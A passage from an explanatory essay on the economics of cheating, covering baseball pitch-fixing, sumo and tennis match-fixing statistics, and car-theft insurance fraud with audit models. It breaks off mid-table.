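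The pitchers had far more to lose. Ortiz earned $782,600 in 2025. If discovery cost him just one year's pay, $5,000 was worth taking only if he thought the chance of discovery was below about 0.6%. For Clase, whose contract averaged $4 million a year, the limit was about 0.1%. Defence lawyers asked the jury why either man would risk his career for so little. Prosecutors answered that Clase had less than $3,500 in the bank, owed American Express $62,000, and had found a way to be a hero to his friends without spending his own money, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026). A favour to friends is part of R even though it isn't money. Clase may also have thought that nobody would notice.

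His lawyers also disputed that the scheme was fraud. Ferrara, Gerdes, Bronson and colleagues (2026) argued in *Motion to Dismiss Count One of Indictment* that the bettors had made no false statement, because a betting app gives customers nowhere to make one, and that at most they had broken house rules. Matsumoto rejected this in September 2026, comparing the bets to a rigged bid, which implies that it is genuine without anyone saying so. The distinction greatly affects F, because a bettor who breaks house rules might lose an account and have the bet voided, whereas fraud can mean prison. The pitchers face a guideline range of up to nine years, and the judge has not yet set a sentencing date.

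### Why one pitch is cheap to arrange

A pitcher can miss the strike zone without anyone's help, and doing so does the team little harm. A single ball is a quarter of the way to a walk, and The Ringer (2025) notes that the first pitch of an outing or inning tends to matter less than later ones. Associated Press' *A closer look at the pitches by Clase, Ortiz* reports what happened next in ten of the games. Cleveland won five of the eight games in which Clase threw the pitch, and three of the eight batters reached base, which is not far from normal. The two Ortiz pitches seem to have done more harm. One batter walked and scored the first run of a five-run inning, and the other hit a home run two pitches later. Nobody can tell whether a strike would have changed either result. Most of the harm falls on the team, so it adds little to the pitcher's own c.

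A deliberate miss also looks like an ordinary one. Pitchers often aim outside the zone to tempt the batter into swinging. Bo Naylor, who caught seven of the suspect Clase pitches, testified that he had seen nothing unusual about them, Inquisitr reports. The prosecutor replied that "a pitch can be both strategically sound and fixed". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) makes a similar point about the pitch of 19 May 2023, which only had to be faster than about 95 mph and which Clase threw at his average speed.

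Since roughly half of such pitches miss anyway, the evidence has to come from the bets and the messages around them.

A pitcher can't fully control how a pitch is counted, though. On 28 May 2025 Clase threw outside the strike zone, but the batter swung and missed, so the pitch counted as a strike and the bettors lost.

### Combined bets

A parlay combines several bets, called legs, and pays only if all of them win. At fair odds, each even-chance leg doubles the payout, so five winning legs turn 100 into 3,200. The chance of winning all five is 1 in 32, so the bet is worth 100 on average. If a bettor can fix one leg, the chance of winning the other four is 1 in 16. The payout is still 3,200, so the bet is now worth 200 on average.

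In general, fixing a leg with base chance p replaces p with 1 in the product of the chances, which multiplies the bet's expected value by 1/p. If p were 10%, the same stake of 100 would be worth 1,000 on average.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one bettor placed about 16 parlays between 2023 and 2025, each with a leg on one of eight Clase pitches being a ball. About seven of the eight pitches were balls; the exception was on 28 May. Fixing a leg that would otherwise have an even chance of winning doubles the bet's expected value if the fix always works, and multiplies it by 1.75 if the fix works seven times in eight. Prosecutors did not list the other legs or report how many of the parlays won. The bets on Ortiz's pitches appear to have been single bets.

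Prosecutors wrote that the bettors used parlays to generate larger returns. Parlays pay more when they win, but they don't earn more on average. A single bet of 100 on a fixed even-chance pitch returns 200 every time, while the five-leg parlay averages the same 200 but loses 15 times out of 16. Bookmakers' margins make the parlay worse still. If each winning leg multiplies the stake by 1.9 instead of 2, the single bet returns 190 and the parlay about 155 on average.

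When the bookmaker limits bets on the pitch itself, parlays let the bettor stake more on the same fixed event. They may also look more like ordinary gambling, since few people would suspect a ticket that includes four legs that aren't fixed.

Combined bets are far more profitable when the cheat controls more than one leg. Several of the bets on Clase required a pitch to be both a ball and slower than a stated speed, and he could decide both. If a ball has a chance of 1/2, a slow pitch has a chance of 1/4, and the two are independent, a fair combined bet turns 100 into 800. A pitcher who controls both makes that payout nearly certain. In practice, slow pitches may miss the strike zone more often than fast ones, so a careful bookmaker would offer a smaller payout.

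### The $200 limit

The day after prosecutors unsealed the first indictment, Major League Baseball announced that its authorised bookmakers would cap pitch-level bets at $200 and exclude them from parlays. According to MLB (2025), these bookmakers account for over 98% of the American betting market.

The cap works on R. At even odds, a bet of $200 pays $400 and is worth $200 to someone who just waits, so arranging the pitch pays only if

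(1 − d) × 400 − dF − c > 200.

Even with no chance of being caught, a bettor would lose money by paying a bribe of more than $200 to win one such bet. He would have to win 50 bets at the maximum to recover the $10,000 allegedly paid for the pitch of 15 June. The cap deters less when the pitcher asks for nothing, as Clase apparently did before April 2025.

Excluding the pitches from parlays also limits R. Bettors can't multiply the payout by adding a second fixed leg, or stake thousands on a pitch by attaching it to a football result. Neither measure directly changes p, c or F. The effect on d is harder to guess, because a $200 bet attracts less attention than a $5,000 one, but winning a large sum now requires more accounts and more people, any of whom might talk.

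The bettors in this case already used several accounts. One of them had accounts with two bookmakers and got someone else to open another for him. TSN names 23 companies covered by the agreement. If all of them offered the bet and accepted the same customer, one person could stake $4,600 on a pitch without exceeding any company's limit, and three friends could stake more than the $13,000 the bettors placed on 15 June. The cap would work much better if it applied to a person's total across all bookmakers, but the companies would have to share customer records to enforce it.

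Bookmakers outside the agreement can set their own limits, including Bovada, the offshore company that took the Super Bowl bets. The agreement also does not cover bets on a player's performance over a whole game, which the league considers safer because they usually depend on several events and more than one person. Most do, but Jontay Porter settled a bet on his rebounds just by leaving the court.

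All the pitches at issue in the trial were thrown before the limits existed, so the case can't show whether the limits work. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had wanted to ban such bets altogether. Others propose banning any contract whose outcome one person can decide.

### Whether legal betting exposes fixing

DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest American bookmakers, argue that the legal market's ability to detect cheats will deter them. The way this case came to light supports their argument. Sports Illustrated reported that IC360, a firm that monitors betting, alerted bookmakers in June 2025 to suspicious bets on Ortiz's two pitches, placed in Ohio, New York and New Jersey. FanDuel also flagged the betting on the second pitch, and the league began investigating within days. By 11 July the FBI had both pitchers' phones. An illegal bookmaker would have had little reason to report the bets,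 and probably would not have wanted the FBI to see its customer records.

There is also some evidence that scrutiny deters fixing. Purdum (2026), in *Witness*, reported a bettor's testimony that the tips on Clase's pitches stopped when a gambling scandal involving the baseball star Shohei Ohtani's interpreter brought more scrutiny. The effect was evidently temporary, since prosecutors accused Clase of fixing a playoff pitch in October 2024 and several more the following spring.

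On the other side, legal bookmakers offered the single-pitch bets, and they accepted them on Clase's pitches for two years before the alert about Ortiz. Legal betting has spread to 39 states since 2018, and prosecutors have also charged several basketball players. A rise in scandals could come from more fixing or from better detection of the same amount of fixing, so counting scandals cannot settle the argument.

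The case allows a rough estimate of d, the chance of discovery per pitch. If the alert came after about 20 arranged pitches, the chance was around 5%, and if it came after 50, around 2%. Given the pitchers' salaries, both figures are many times higher than the highest chance at which they would have profited on average. At 5%, the bettors on 15 June would still have profited on average if the penalty was equivalent to a loss of less than $34,000. The true chance is probably lower, because the estimate comes from a scheme that investigators discovered and can't account for any they missed.

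## Sumo and tennis: statistical evidence of fixed matches

Suspicious bets exposed the baseball scheme, but athletes can also fix contests that nobody bets on. Sumo wrestlers did this for years, and two economists found evidence of it using only match results.

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studied Japan's top 66 or so wrestlers, who fight 15 bouts in each of six tournaments a year. A wrestler who wins at least eight bouts rises in the rankings, and one who wins seven or fewer falls. Most extra wins are worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt roughly estimated that each place was worth $3,000 a year, which makes the eighth win worth about $33,000 and most others about $9,000.

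### Why the eighth win was cheap to buy

Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day, and each has an even chance of winning. The first has $33,000 at stake and the second has $9,000. If the second agrees to lose, the first gains $16,500 on average and the second gives up $4,500. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off, so the first may be able to buy a win worth $33,000 to him for little more than $4,500, about a seventh of its value.

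In the condition for acting, R is $33,000, p is one half, and c is the payment. At a price of $4,500 and with no penalty, the deal pays whenever the chance of detection is below about 36%. Neither result of the bout is unlikely, but fixing it is still worthwhile because the loser gives up so little. If exposure would cost each man $170,000, roughly a year's income for the fortieth-ranked wrestler, and the buyer also has to compensate the seller for that risk, the chance of detection must be below about 3% for the deal to pay.

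Instead of paying cash, the buyer can agree to lose a later bout. In *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, Hori and Iwamoto work out when wrestlers would prefer this. It suits a buyer who has trouble raising money, expects to meet the same opponent soon, and will need a win less by then. Star wrestlers would usually rather pay cash, since they have the money and would probably win the later bout if they fought it honestly. Fixing a bout also reduces both wrestlers' risk of injury.

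### The results on the last days

Duggan and Levitt examined over 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight.

The economists then looked at wrestlers "on the margin", those who could still finish with exactly eight wins and seven losses. On day 15, the last day, a wrestler on the margin won about 25 percentage points more often than expected against an opponent who was not. The excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 points on day 13, and there was none on day 11. Adjusting for each wrestler's ability, or for the results of the same two men's other matches, hardly changed these figures.

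If fixing explains the whole excess on the last day, wrestlers fixed about half of these bouts. The wrestler on the margin would win all of the fixed bouts and half of the others, or 75% overall. Two thirds of his wins would be fixed, but the win rates don't show which ones.

### Whether they just tried harder

Wrestlers who need a win have good reason to try harder, which could also produce these results. Duggan and Levitt tested this explanation by looking at the next match between the same two men. Wrestlers who had won on the margin won that match about 10 percentage points less often than in the surrounding meetings, and their results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost on the margin showed no such drop. This pattern fits an arrangement in which winners return the favor by losing the next match, and it is hard to explain by extra effort, which would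 not obviously make only the winners do worse later.

The economists estimated that wrestlers repaid about two thirds of the extra wins this way. They suspected that cash covered the rest but had no direct evidence of payments. Their estimate seems to compare the 10-point dip, which follows only bouts that the wrestler on the margin won, with the 15-point excess across all bouts on the margin. Across all of those bouts, the dip is about 7 points, which would mean that wrestlers repaid a little under half of the extra wins and that cash may have covered more.

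The excess vanished when the opponent was in the running for one of the tournament's cash prizes and so had more to lose by giving up the bout. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the wrestler on the margin won 26 percentage points more often than usual, but there was no clear excess in bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler. Honest wrestlers presumably also try harder when they need a win, but this doesn't seem to have helped them much. The accusers had seen the bout results too, which weakens this test a little.

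The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of fixing, when wrestlers on the margin did no better than chance. Three tournaments is a small sample, and in one of the three versions of the calculation the drop was not statistically significant. Still, the drop fits fixing better than extra effort, because publicity should not stop a wrestler from trying hard, but a small rise in the chance of detection could easily make a deal unprofitable.

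### The 2011 scandal and later studies

Until February 2011, Japan's sumo association denied that wrestlers fixed bouts. That month, police investigating a scandal over bets on baseball found text messages about fixing on wrestlers' phones. The association cancelled its spring tournament and sanctioned 23 people, telling most of them to retire. Taipei Times (2011) reported that there was no evidence so far that anyone had bet on the fixed bouts.

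Hori and Iwamoto extended the analysis to July 2012. The table shows their results for the top two divisions, excluding the star wrestlers, in percentage points with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Period | Excess wins on the margin, last day | Change in the next tournament after winning on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27 ± 5 | −14.5 ± 4 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 11 ± 5 | −3 ± 5 |
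| May 2011 to July 2012 | 7 ± 15 | −3 ± 18 |

Fixing had apparently become less common well before the scandal. Hori and Iwamoto conclude that it then fell to a level that statistics could not detect. Their data show no detectable fixing in the last period, but that period covers only eight tournaments, and the margin of error is wide enough to include both no fixing and as much as in the previous decade.

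The sanctions allowed a better test of the method because investigators had independently linked the sanctioned wrestlers to fixing. Between 2000 and the scandal, wrestlers on the margin in the last three days had an excess of about 20 points when both men were later sanctioned, 12 points when one was, and 4.5 points when neither was. The 4.5-point excess could come from fixers who escaped punishment or from honest effort.

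Trainees in the lower divisions have only seven bouts in a tournament, and their fourth win brings a similar jump in rank. Yet trainees who needed that win won no more often than usual, even against opponents who did not need one. Hori and Iwamoto point out that trainees have little money and seldom meet the same opponent in the next tournament. Most of their late bouts are also between men with the same record, and when both need the win, neither will sell it for a low price. If effort alone explained the results at the top, we would expect trainees to win at least slightly more often when they needed to.

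*Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar, 2024) found the same repayment pattern in results from 1983 to 2019. Wrestlers did about 7 points worse at the next meeting after winning on the margin, but only 1 point worse after losing, which could be chance. The paper combines the years before and after the 2011 scandal, so its figures don't show whether repayment stopped afterward.

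Similar thresholds exist in football, where finishing one place higher can save a team from relegation to a lower division. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) cites a study of matches between a team in immediate danger of relegation and one with nothing at stake. The team in danger got the result it needed more often in more corrupt countries.

Some thresholds let both sides benefit from the same result. In the last round of group matches at football's European Championship, a draw may be enough to send both teams through. Kashaev and colleagues tested 53 such last-round matches and rejected the idea that each team was responding only to its own situation. This does not prove that anyone made a deal, since two teams that are happy with a draw can both stop attacking without discussing it.

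### Tennis: losing alone

Fixing a sumo bout takes two people, but a tennis player can lose a match on purpose without the opponent knowing. If the player is the favourite, losing is also more profitable to arrange than winning. Suppose she has a 95% chance of winning. At fair odds, a bet of 1,000 on her opponent returns 20,000, and she can guarantee that result by herself. The same bet on her returns only 1,053, and guaranteeing her win would require bribing the opponent.

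A player who loses on purpose gives up whatever the win was worth to her, which can be very little at the lowest professional level. A tournament at that level offers $15,000 in total prize money. Even if 32 singles players shared it equally and doubles players got nothing, each would receive less than $470, before paying for travel and hotels. According to RNZ, the lawyer Adam Lewis said in 2018 that only the top 250 women and top 350 men earned enough to break even, not counting the cost of a coach. There were 15,000 nominal professionals, so about 96% of them were losing money.

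In December 2025, the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which polices corruption and doping in tennis, banned the French player Quentin Folliot for 20 years for 27 breaches of its rules. EssentiallySports (2026) reports that the agency also fined him $70,000 and ordered him to repay more than $44,000 in corrupt payments. Those payments average about $1,600 per breach, though not every breach is necessarily a fixed match.

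Now suppose the 95% favourite would gain $300 from winning, counting both prize money and ranking points. Losing on purpose costs her 95% of that, or $285. If she has staked $1,000 on her opponent, losing deliberately pays better than playing honestly when

(1 − d) × 20,000 − dF − 285 > 1,000.

With no penalty, this holds for any chance of detection below about 94%. A fine of $70,000 lowers the limit to about 21%. A long ban may not lower it much further if she is already losing money on tennis.

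Some players already intend to lose for other reasons. Lewis called it "a small step" from that to betting on the loss or telling others about it. For such a player, c is close to zero.

### Alerts and sanctions

Lewis was one of three lawyers who carried out the Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis. Its interim report found a serious problem at the sport's lower levels but no widespread problem at the top, according to Associated Press (2018). One interviewee called the lower-level problem a "tsunami". Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin (2018) published their final report that December.

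Today bookmakers send the ITIA an alert when they see suspicious betting on a match. The table combines figures from the ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* with figures for the first half of 2026 from two quarterly updates by the agency's chief executive. The first update is Moorhouse (2026), *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the ITIA*.

| Level of tournament | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
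|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level ($15,000 events) | 46 | 20 | 10 |
| Rest of the World Tennis Tour, the bottom tier | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Challenger events, the next tier of men's tennis | 23 | 28 | 7 |
| Higher levels | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 95 | 68 | 31 |

Alerts fell in 2025, but there were 31 in the first half of 2026, up from 19 in the same months of 2025. Most come from the lower levels, where most matches are also played, so the table doesn't show how likely a match at each level is to cause an alert. Focus Gaming News' *IBIA report shows rise in suspicious betting alerts* quotes the head of the betting industry's monitoring body as saying that football and tennis accounted for most suspicious betting in 2025.

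The ITIA sanctioned 47 people under its anti-corruption rules in 2025, with suspensions ranging from six weeks to life. It announced another 17 sanctions in the first half of 2026, including nine in the second quarterly update, from Moorhouse. Not all of them were for match-fixing, because the rules also ban players from betting on tennis.

Several recent cases involved networks. In June 2026, the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld a ten-year ban on the French player Thomas Setodji. *El TAS mantiene 10 años de sanción al tenista francés Setodji* (Libertad Digital, 2026) links him to a Belgian match-fixing network led by Grigor Sargsyan. In October, the International Tennis Integrity Agency banned the Serbian player Stefan Milićević for 24 years for fixing matches and recruiting other players. He never answered the charges, according to *ITIA Bans Serbian Tennis Player for 24 Years* (Tupikova,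 2026). Daniel Salazar of Colombia received a much lighter penalty for fixing and betting, a $10,000 fine and a suspension until May 2028 (Tupikova, 2026, *ITIA Suspends Daniel Salazar Over Match-Fixing and Tennis Bets*).

### What betting data can show

An alert justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that a match was fixed. The ITIA lists several innocent causes of unusual betting, including badly set odds, well-informed bettors, and tired or unfit players. Bookmakers flagged an early-round doubles match at Wimbledon, but a full investigation found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to an earlier update from Moorhouse.

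False alarms are hard to avoid because fixed matches are probably a small share of the total. Associated Press' *4 Wimbledon, French Open matches flagged for unusual betting* reported 53 alerts in a quarter with more than 31,000 professional matches, or about one alert per 600 matches. Suppose players had fixed 100 of those matches, and bookmakers flagged 30 of the 100 along with one in every thousand honest matches. They would raise 30 correct alerts and about 31 false ones.

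A similar confusion arose recently in chess, when the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points from 46 online games, arguing that such a streak was extremely unlikely. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an honest player would have such a streak with the chance that a player who had one is honest. They estimate a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated. That figure depends on a starting estimate based on the views of another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, and someone who began with more suspicion would get a lower number.

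Betting data also misses some fixed matches. In 2025 the ITIA proved more cases involving behaviour that had not triggered a betting alert than behaviour that had. The alerts come from regulated bookmakers, so a fixer can reduce the risk of detection by betting elsewhere or by placing bets too small to attract attention. The agency also relies on police forces and on reports from players, who can now contact it anonymously through WhatsApp.

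Proven cases come only from fixers who were caught, which limits their value for training a statistical model to improve the alerts. If careful fixers bet differently, such a model could identify nearly every past case and still miss most current ones, and testing it on more proven cases would not reveal the problem. Duggan and Levitt avoided this bias by starting from an incentive that all wrestlers shared and examining every bout, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

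The method used for sumo would be difficult to apply to tennis betting, where nothing like a wrestler's eighth win shows in advance which matches are worth fixing. Suppose 1% of players with a 95% chance of winning lose on purpose. Their defeats rise from 5% to 5.95% of matches, and about one defeat in six is deliberate. An analyst would need roughly 2,000 such matches to distinguish the increase from chance, along with odds accurate to well within one percentage point. Long shots also tend to be overpriced, meaning that they win less often than their odds imply, so fixing on that scale could easily go unnoticed in the results.

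### Higher prizes and less data

The review panel's interim report found that problems were greatest where prize money was lowest relative to costs, according to beIN Sports. Those tournaments also attracted the least public attention and offered players the poorest prospects, so although the finding suggests that higher prizes would help, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money.

Sumo is evidence against a simple link between low pay and match-fixing. Wrestlers who earned around $170,000 a year traded bouts, while trainees, who earned $15,000 at most, apparently did not. Pay mattered less than the fact that one wrestler often needed the win much more than the other.

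In the earlier example, a bettor who stands to collect $20,000 on a $1,000 stake can offer the favourite up to $19,000 to lose. If there were no risk of detection, the favourite would refuse only if winning the match was worth at least $20,000 to her, more than the whole prize fund of the smallest tournaments. A bribe of $1,600 is much easier to outbid with prize money, since she would refuse it if a win was worth about $1,700. Higher prizes would also make a ban more costly, because more players would be earning a living they could lose.

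The other proposal is to give bookmakers less data. The International Tennis Federation sold live scoring data from its lower-level events in 2012, which made it far easier to bet on obscure matches. Lewis said that alerts about suspicious betting rose from three that year to 240 in 2016. Some of that rise would have happened without more fixing, because bookmakers can only report suspicious betting on matches they offer. The timing supports the panel's criticism of the sale but doesn't show how much fixing the sale caused.

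The interim report proposed ending data sales for events with prize funds of $15,000 and $25,000. The final report recommended no live scores or streaming for the lowest tier, according to Tennis365's *Independent Review Panel recommends no live streaming of lowest-tier events*. Sportradar, which held the data contract and so had a financial interest, objected that a blanket ban could create a black market. The objection is reasonable. If spectators sent scores to unregulated bookmakers, there might be less money to win on each match, but there might also be nobody to alert the ITIA.

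Regulated bookmakers reported 20 suspicious matches at the lowest level in 2025, so they evidently still take bets there. If the figures are comparable, total alerts have fallen by more than two thirds since 2016. Investigators have broken up networks and banned many players since then, and some fixers may have learned to avoid the bookmakers who report them, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of prize money or data sales.

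## Car theft insurance and the economics of fraud

An owner who stages the theft of an insured car usually has to give up the car, so the fraud pays only if the insurer provides more than the car is worth. Ordinary policies prevent this by paying no more than the car's current value. But in the late 1980s, Canadian insurers began selling a replacement cost endorsement, an addition to the policy that gives the owner of a stolen car a new one. Dionne and Gagné (2002), in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance*, found that Québec owners with this endorsement were more likely to report a theft when the endorsement was about to expire.

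### A new car for an old one

*Replacement cost and replacement insurance*, a guide from Québec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, gives the example of a truck bought for $30,000. If the truck is worth $10,000 a few years later, ordinary insurance pays at most $10,000.

The endorsement removed the deduction for depreciation, usually for 24 months after the owner took delivery of a new car. Under the standard clause, reprinted in *Assurance valeur à neuf et vols d'automobiles* (Bujold, Dionne and Gagné, 1997), the owner could demand a new vehicle with the same characteristics and equipment after a total loss, at the insurer's expense. If the whole car was stolen, the owner paid no deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder normally bears. The old car lost value every month while the right to a new one stayed the same, so the amount the owner could gain from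 a theft grew until the cover expired. At a conference in 1992, a Montréal police official, Marcel Lemay, called the endorsement an invitation to have one's car replaced around the 23rd month.

*The Indemnity Principle From a Financial to a Functional Paradigm* (2023) describes how nineteenth-century American property insurers paid only the depreciated value of what the owner had lost, partly because people associated insurance with gambling and feared moral hazard. This rule protected insurers from arson, but it often left honest owners without enough money to rebuild after a fire. By the 1960s, replacement cost cover had become standard.

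### When the owner gains

The condition for acting needs one change here, because the owner loses the object as well as collecting the payment. Let V be what the car is worth to its owner and I the value of the payout. An owner who waits keeps the car with probability 1 − p and receives the payout with probability p, the chance of a genuine theft before the cover expires. An owner who stages a theft loses the car for certain and pays c, then receives I if nobody discovers the fraud and pays F if somebody does. Staging the theft is better when

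(1 − d)I − dF − c > (1 − p)V + pI,

which can be rearranged as

(1 − p)(I − V) > c + d(I + F).

If the payout is no more than the car is worth, an owner who arranges its theft breaks even or loses, even if discovery is impossible. If the payout is higher, the owner's gain depends on the difference between the payout and the car's value, but the owner risks the whole payout.

Suppose a new car costs 30,000 but would fetch only 27,000 the day after it leaves the dealer. Bujold and colleagues point out that the owner receives a car instead of cash and could not resell it at the full retail price, so I is 27,000. In the first month the old car is also worth about 27,000, and staging a theft gains nothing. By the 23rd month it is worth 20,000, and the gap is 7,000. If getting rid of the car costs 1,000 and the chance of a genuine theft in the last month is negligible, staging the theft pays when

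7,000 > 1,000 + d(27,000 + F).

With no penalty, this holds for any chance of detection below about 22%. A penalty of 20,000 lowers the limit to about 13%. Once the endorsement has expired, a month or two later, the payout is 20,000 and there is no gain.

Bujold and colleagues used data with about one stolen-car claim per 320 policies. At that rate, a fair yearly premium for 20,000 of theft cover is about 62. If the owner did not also lose a car worth 20,000, staging a theft would pay as well as forcing a long-shot bet to win.

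Insurance up to market value is safe only if the owner actually gives up V. An owner who secretly sells the car for parts, or hides it, recovers some of its value and may profit even from ordinary insurance. An owner who needs money quickly and cannot find a buyer may also profit, because the car is then worth less to them than the market price the insurer pays.

### Separating fraud from carelessness and choice

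Bujold and colleagues examined 130,851 Québec policies issued in 1992, with 408 claims for the theft of a whole car. They reasoned that a real thief does not know what insurance the victim has, so the endorsement should make no difference to the chance of theft after accounting for the region, the driver and the claims record. Across all cars with the endorsement, it made no difference. But for 1990 models, whose cover was closest to expiring, the estimated chance of a theft claim was 0.648%, compared with an average of 0.235% for all other cars.

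That is nearly three times as high, and the effect was statistically significant. But only 831 cars from 1990 had the endorsement, so the difference is about five expected thefts instead of two. The study also doesn't show whether owners staged thefts or just took less care of cars that the insurer would replace. The two can be hard to separate even in principle, for example when an owner leaves the car unlocked with the keys inside, hoping somebody will take it.

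Dionne and Gagné designed their 2002 study to separate these explanations. They tested whether a theft claim helped predict that the owner had bought the endorsement, after allowing for what the insurer already knew about the owner and the car. They ran the test separately for thefts early and late in the coverage period, and for thefts of the whole car and of parts such as wheels or the radio. Owners have little reason to stage a theft of parts, because it would not get them a new car.

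| Explanation | Theft of parts | Theft of the whole car |
|---|---|---|
| Owners at higher risk choose more cover | More claims throughout | More claims throughout |
| Owners with more cover take less care | More claims, especially near expiry | More claims, especially near expiry |
| Owners stage thefts | No difference | More claims only near expiry |
| What the study found | No difference | More claims only near expiry |

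Owners who buy extra cover because they park in a dangerous street should report more thefts from the first month. The study found no early difference, which counts against that explanation. It also found no extra claims for stolen parts, which counts against general carelessness, provided that the same precautions prevent theft of parts and of whole cars. A locked garage prevents both, but keeping the keys out of the ignition mainly protects the whole car. Some of the thefts that the study attributes to fraud may therefore have been real ones that the owner did nothing to prevent.

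The study also compared different owners at different stages of their cover instead of following the same owners over time. In the survey *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud* (2012), Dionne rightly acknowledges the limits of such methods in general and ends with the words "There will always be a lingering doubt!"

Later evidence from Taiwan makes the fraud explanation more convincing. *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?* (Dionne and Wang, 2011) uses policies that the country's largest property and liability insurer wrote between 2000 and 2007. The insurer's one-year endorsement paid what the car had been worth at the start of that year. Owners with the endorsement filed more claims for whole stolen cars as the policy year went on, but not more claims for stolen parts.

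Another Taiwanese policy had no deductible but reduced the payout over the policy year faster than cars lost value. Owners therefore gained most by staging a theft early in the year, and claims for whole cars were more common in the early months. If owners had grown careless or short of money as a policy aged, both policies should have produced more claims at the same point in the policy year.

### Paying to check a claim

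Insurance fraud is possible because usually only the policyholder knows what was lost. Economists have built two main kinds of model for this situation. In models of costly verification, the insurer can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. In models of costly falsification, the policyholder can pay to disguise the truth, and an audit would not help. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) still organises the subject around these two approaches.

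Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification assumes that an audit always reveals the true loss. The insurer must pay the same amount for all claims it does not audit, because policyholders would otherwise report whichever loss brought the largest payment. For payments to rise with the loss, it must audit the larger claims. Audits cost money, and people most need protection from large losses, so under the cheapest useful policy the insurer pays nothing for small losses and audits all other claims. Nobody gains by lying, because the insurer checks every claim it pays. With a deductible of 500, a loss of 400 brings no payment and no audit, while a loss of 5,000 brings an audit and a payment of 4,500.

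Auditing a random share of claims is cheaper than auditing all of them. Someone who invents a loss of 20,000, without giving anything up to do so, gains 20,000 if the insurer does not check and pays a penalty if it does. If the penalty is 20,000, auditing half of all claims is enough to remove the expected gain, and if it is 60,000, auditing a quarter is enough. However, random audits add some uncertainty for policyholders who bought insurance to avoid it, and the best policy is no longer a simple deductible.

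#### Audits that an insurer would rather skip

Both versions assume that the insurer carries out the audits it promised. If the threat of an audit deters everyone, every claim is honest and each audit wastes money. A cost-conscious insurer will stop auditing, policyholders will notice, and some will start to cheat. *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) studies this problem in a market where some policyholders are always honest, others cheat when it pays, and insurers cannot tell them apart.

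Suppose an audit costs 500 and rejecting a false claim saves 20,000. Auditing then saves the insurer money only if more than 2.5% of claims are false. This threshold is the cost of an audit divided by the payment it can save. If the insurer cannot commit in advance to how often it will audit, the share of false claims settles at the threshold, and the insurer audits just often enough to leave potential cheats indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

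A harsher penalty does not reduce fraud in this example. Raising it from 20,000 to 60,000 lets the insurer audit a quarter of claims instead of half, but 2.5% of claims are still false. With 300 honest claims, that rate means about eight false ones, whether 100 or 1,000 policyholders are willing to cheat. If only five are willing, audits would cost more than they save, so all five cheat without being caught.

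Cheaper or better-targeted audits help reduce fraud because they lower the share of false claims at which checking is worthwhile. An insurer might audit only claims with warning signs, such as a theft reported in the last month of replacement cover. *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems* (Schiller, 2003) shows how systems that provide such warning signs can make auditing more effective.

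Real audits are much less reliable than those in the simplest models. Dionne's survey cites an estimate that Canadian insurers detected only 33% of fraud when they audited. In the example above, an audit would then be worth 500 only if at least 7.5% of claims were false. Even an insurer that audited every claim would catch only one cheat in three, so it would need a penalty of at least 40,000 to deter someone from inventing a loss of 20,000.

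The commitment problem can also make it worthwhile to pay out more than the loss. If rejecting a false claim saves 25,000 instead of 20,000, a 500 audit pays for itself when 2% of claims are false rather than 2.5%, so the insurer will tolerate less fraud. In *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, Boyer finds that the best policy overpays large losses and underpays small ones on average.

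That seems to contradict the experience in Québec, but Boyer assumes that policyholders can lie only about the size of a loss and cannot fake the accident. When they can make the insured object disappear, the extra payment gives them a reason to do so.

### Paying to inflate a claim

Sometimes no audit can establish the truth, as when an injured person exaggerates pain or collects receipts for treatment they did not need. The claimant spends time and money on the deception, and the insurer can discourage it only through how it sets payments. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) examines policies that give claimants no reason to falsify. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best such policy pays a fixed amount over one range of outcomes. Over the rest, the payment changes by less than one unit for each one-unit change in the reported outcome.

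If faking a dollar of loss costs 60 cents, a claimant whose policy pays the full dollar makes 40 cents. A policy that pays only 60 cents removes that profit, but it also leaves honest policyholders to cover 40 cents of each extra dollar they really lose. Preventing all exaggeration may therefore hurt policyholders more than it helps them.

Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, found that the best compromise always allows some falsification. Suppose each extra dollar of exaggeration is harder to support than the last, so that inflating a claim by e dollars costs e²/2,000 dollars. A claimant who receives a dollar for each extra dollar claimed will add $1,000, which costs $500 to fake and leaves a profit of $500. One who receives 60 cents per extra dollar will stop at $600, because beyond that point another dollar of exaggeration costs more than it brings in. The money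 wasted on faking falls from $500 to $180.

The insurer knows that everyone with this cost will add 600 and can allow for it. Suppose it pays 1,840 plus 60% of the claim.

| True loss | Claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
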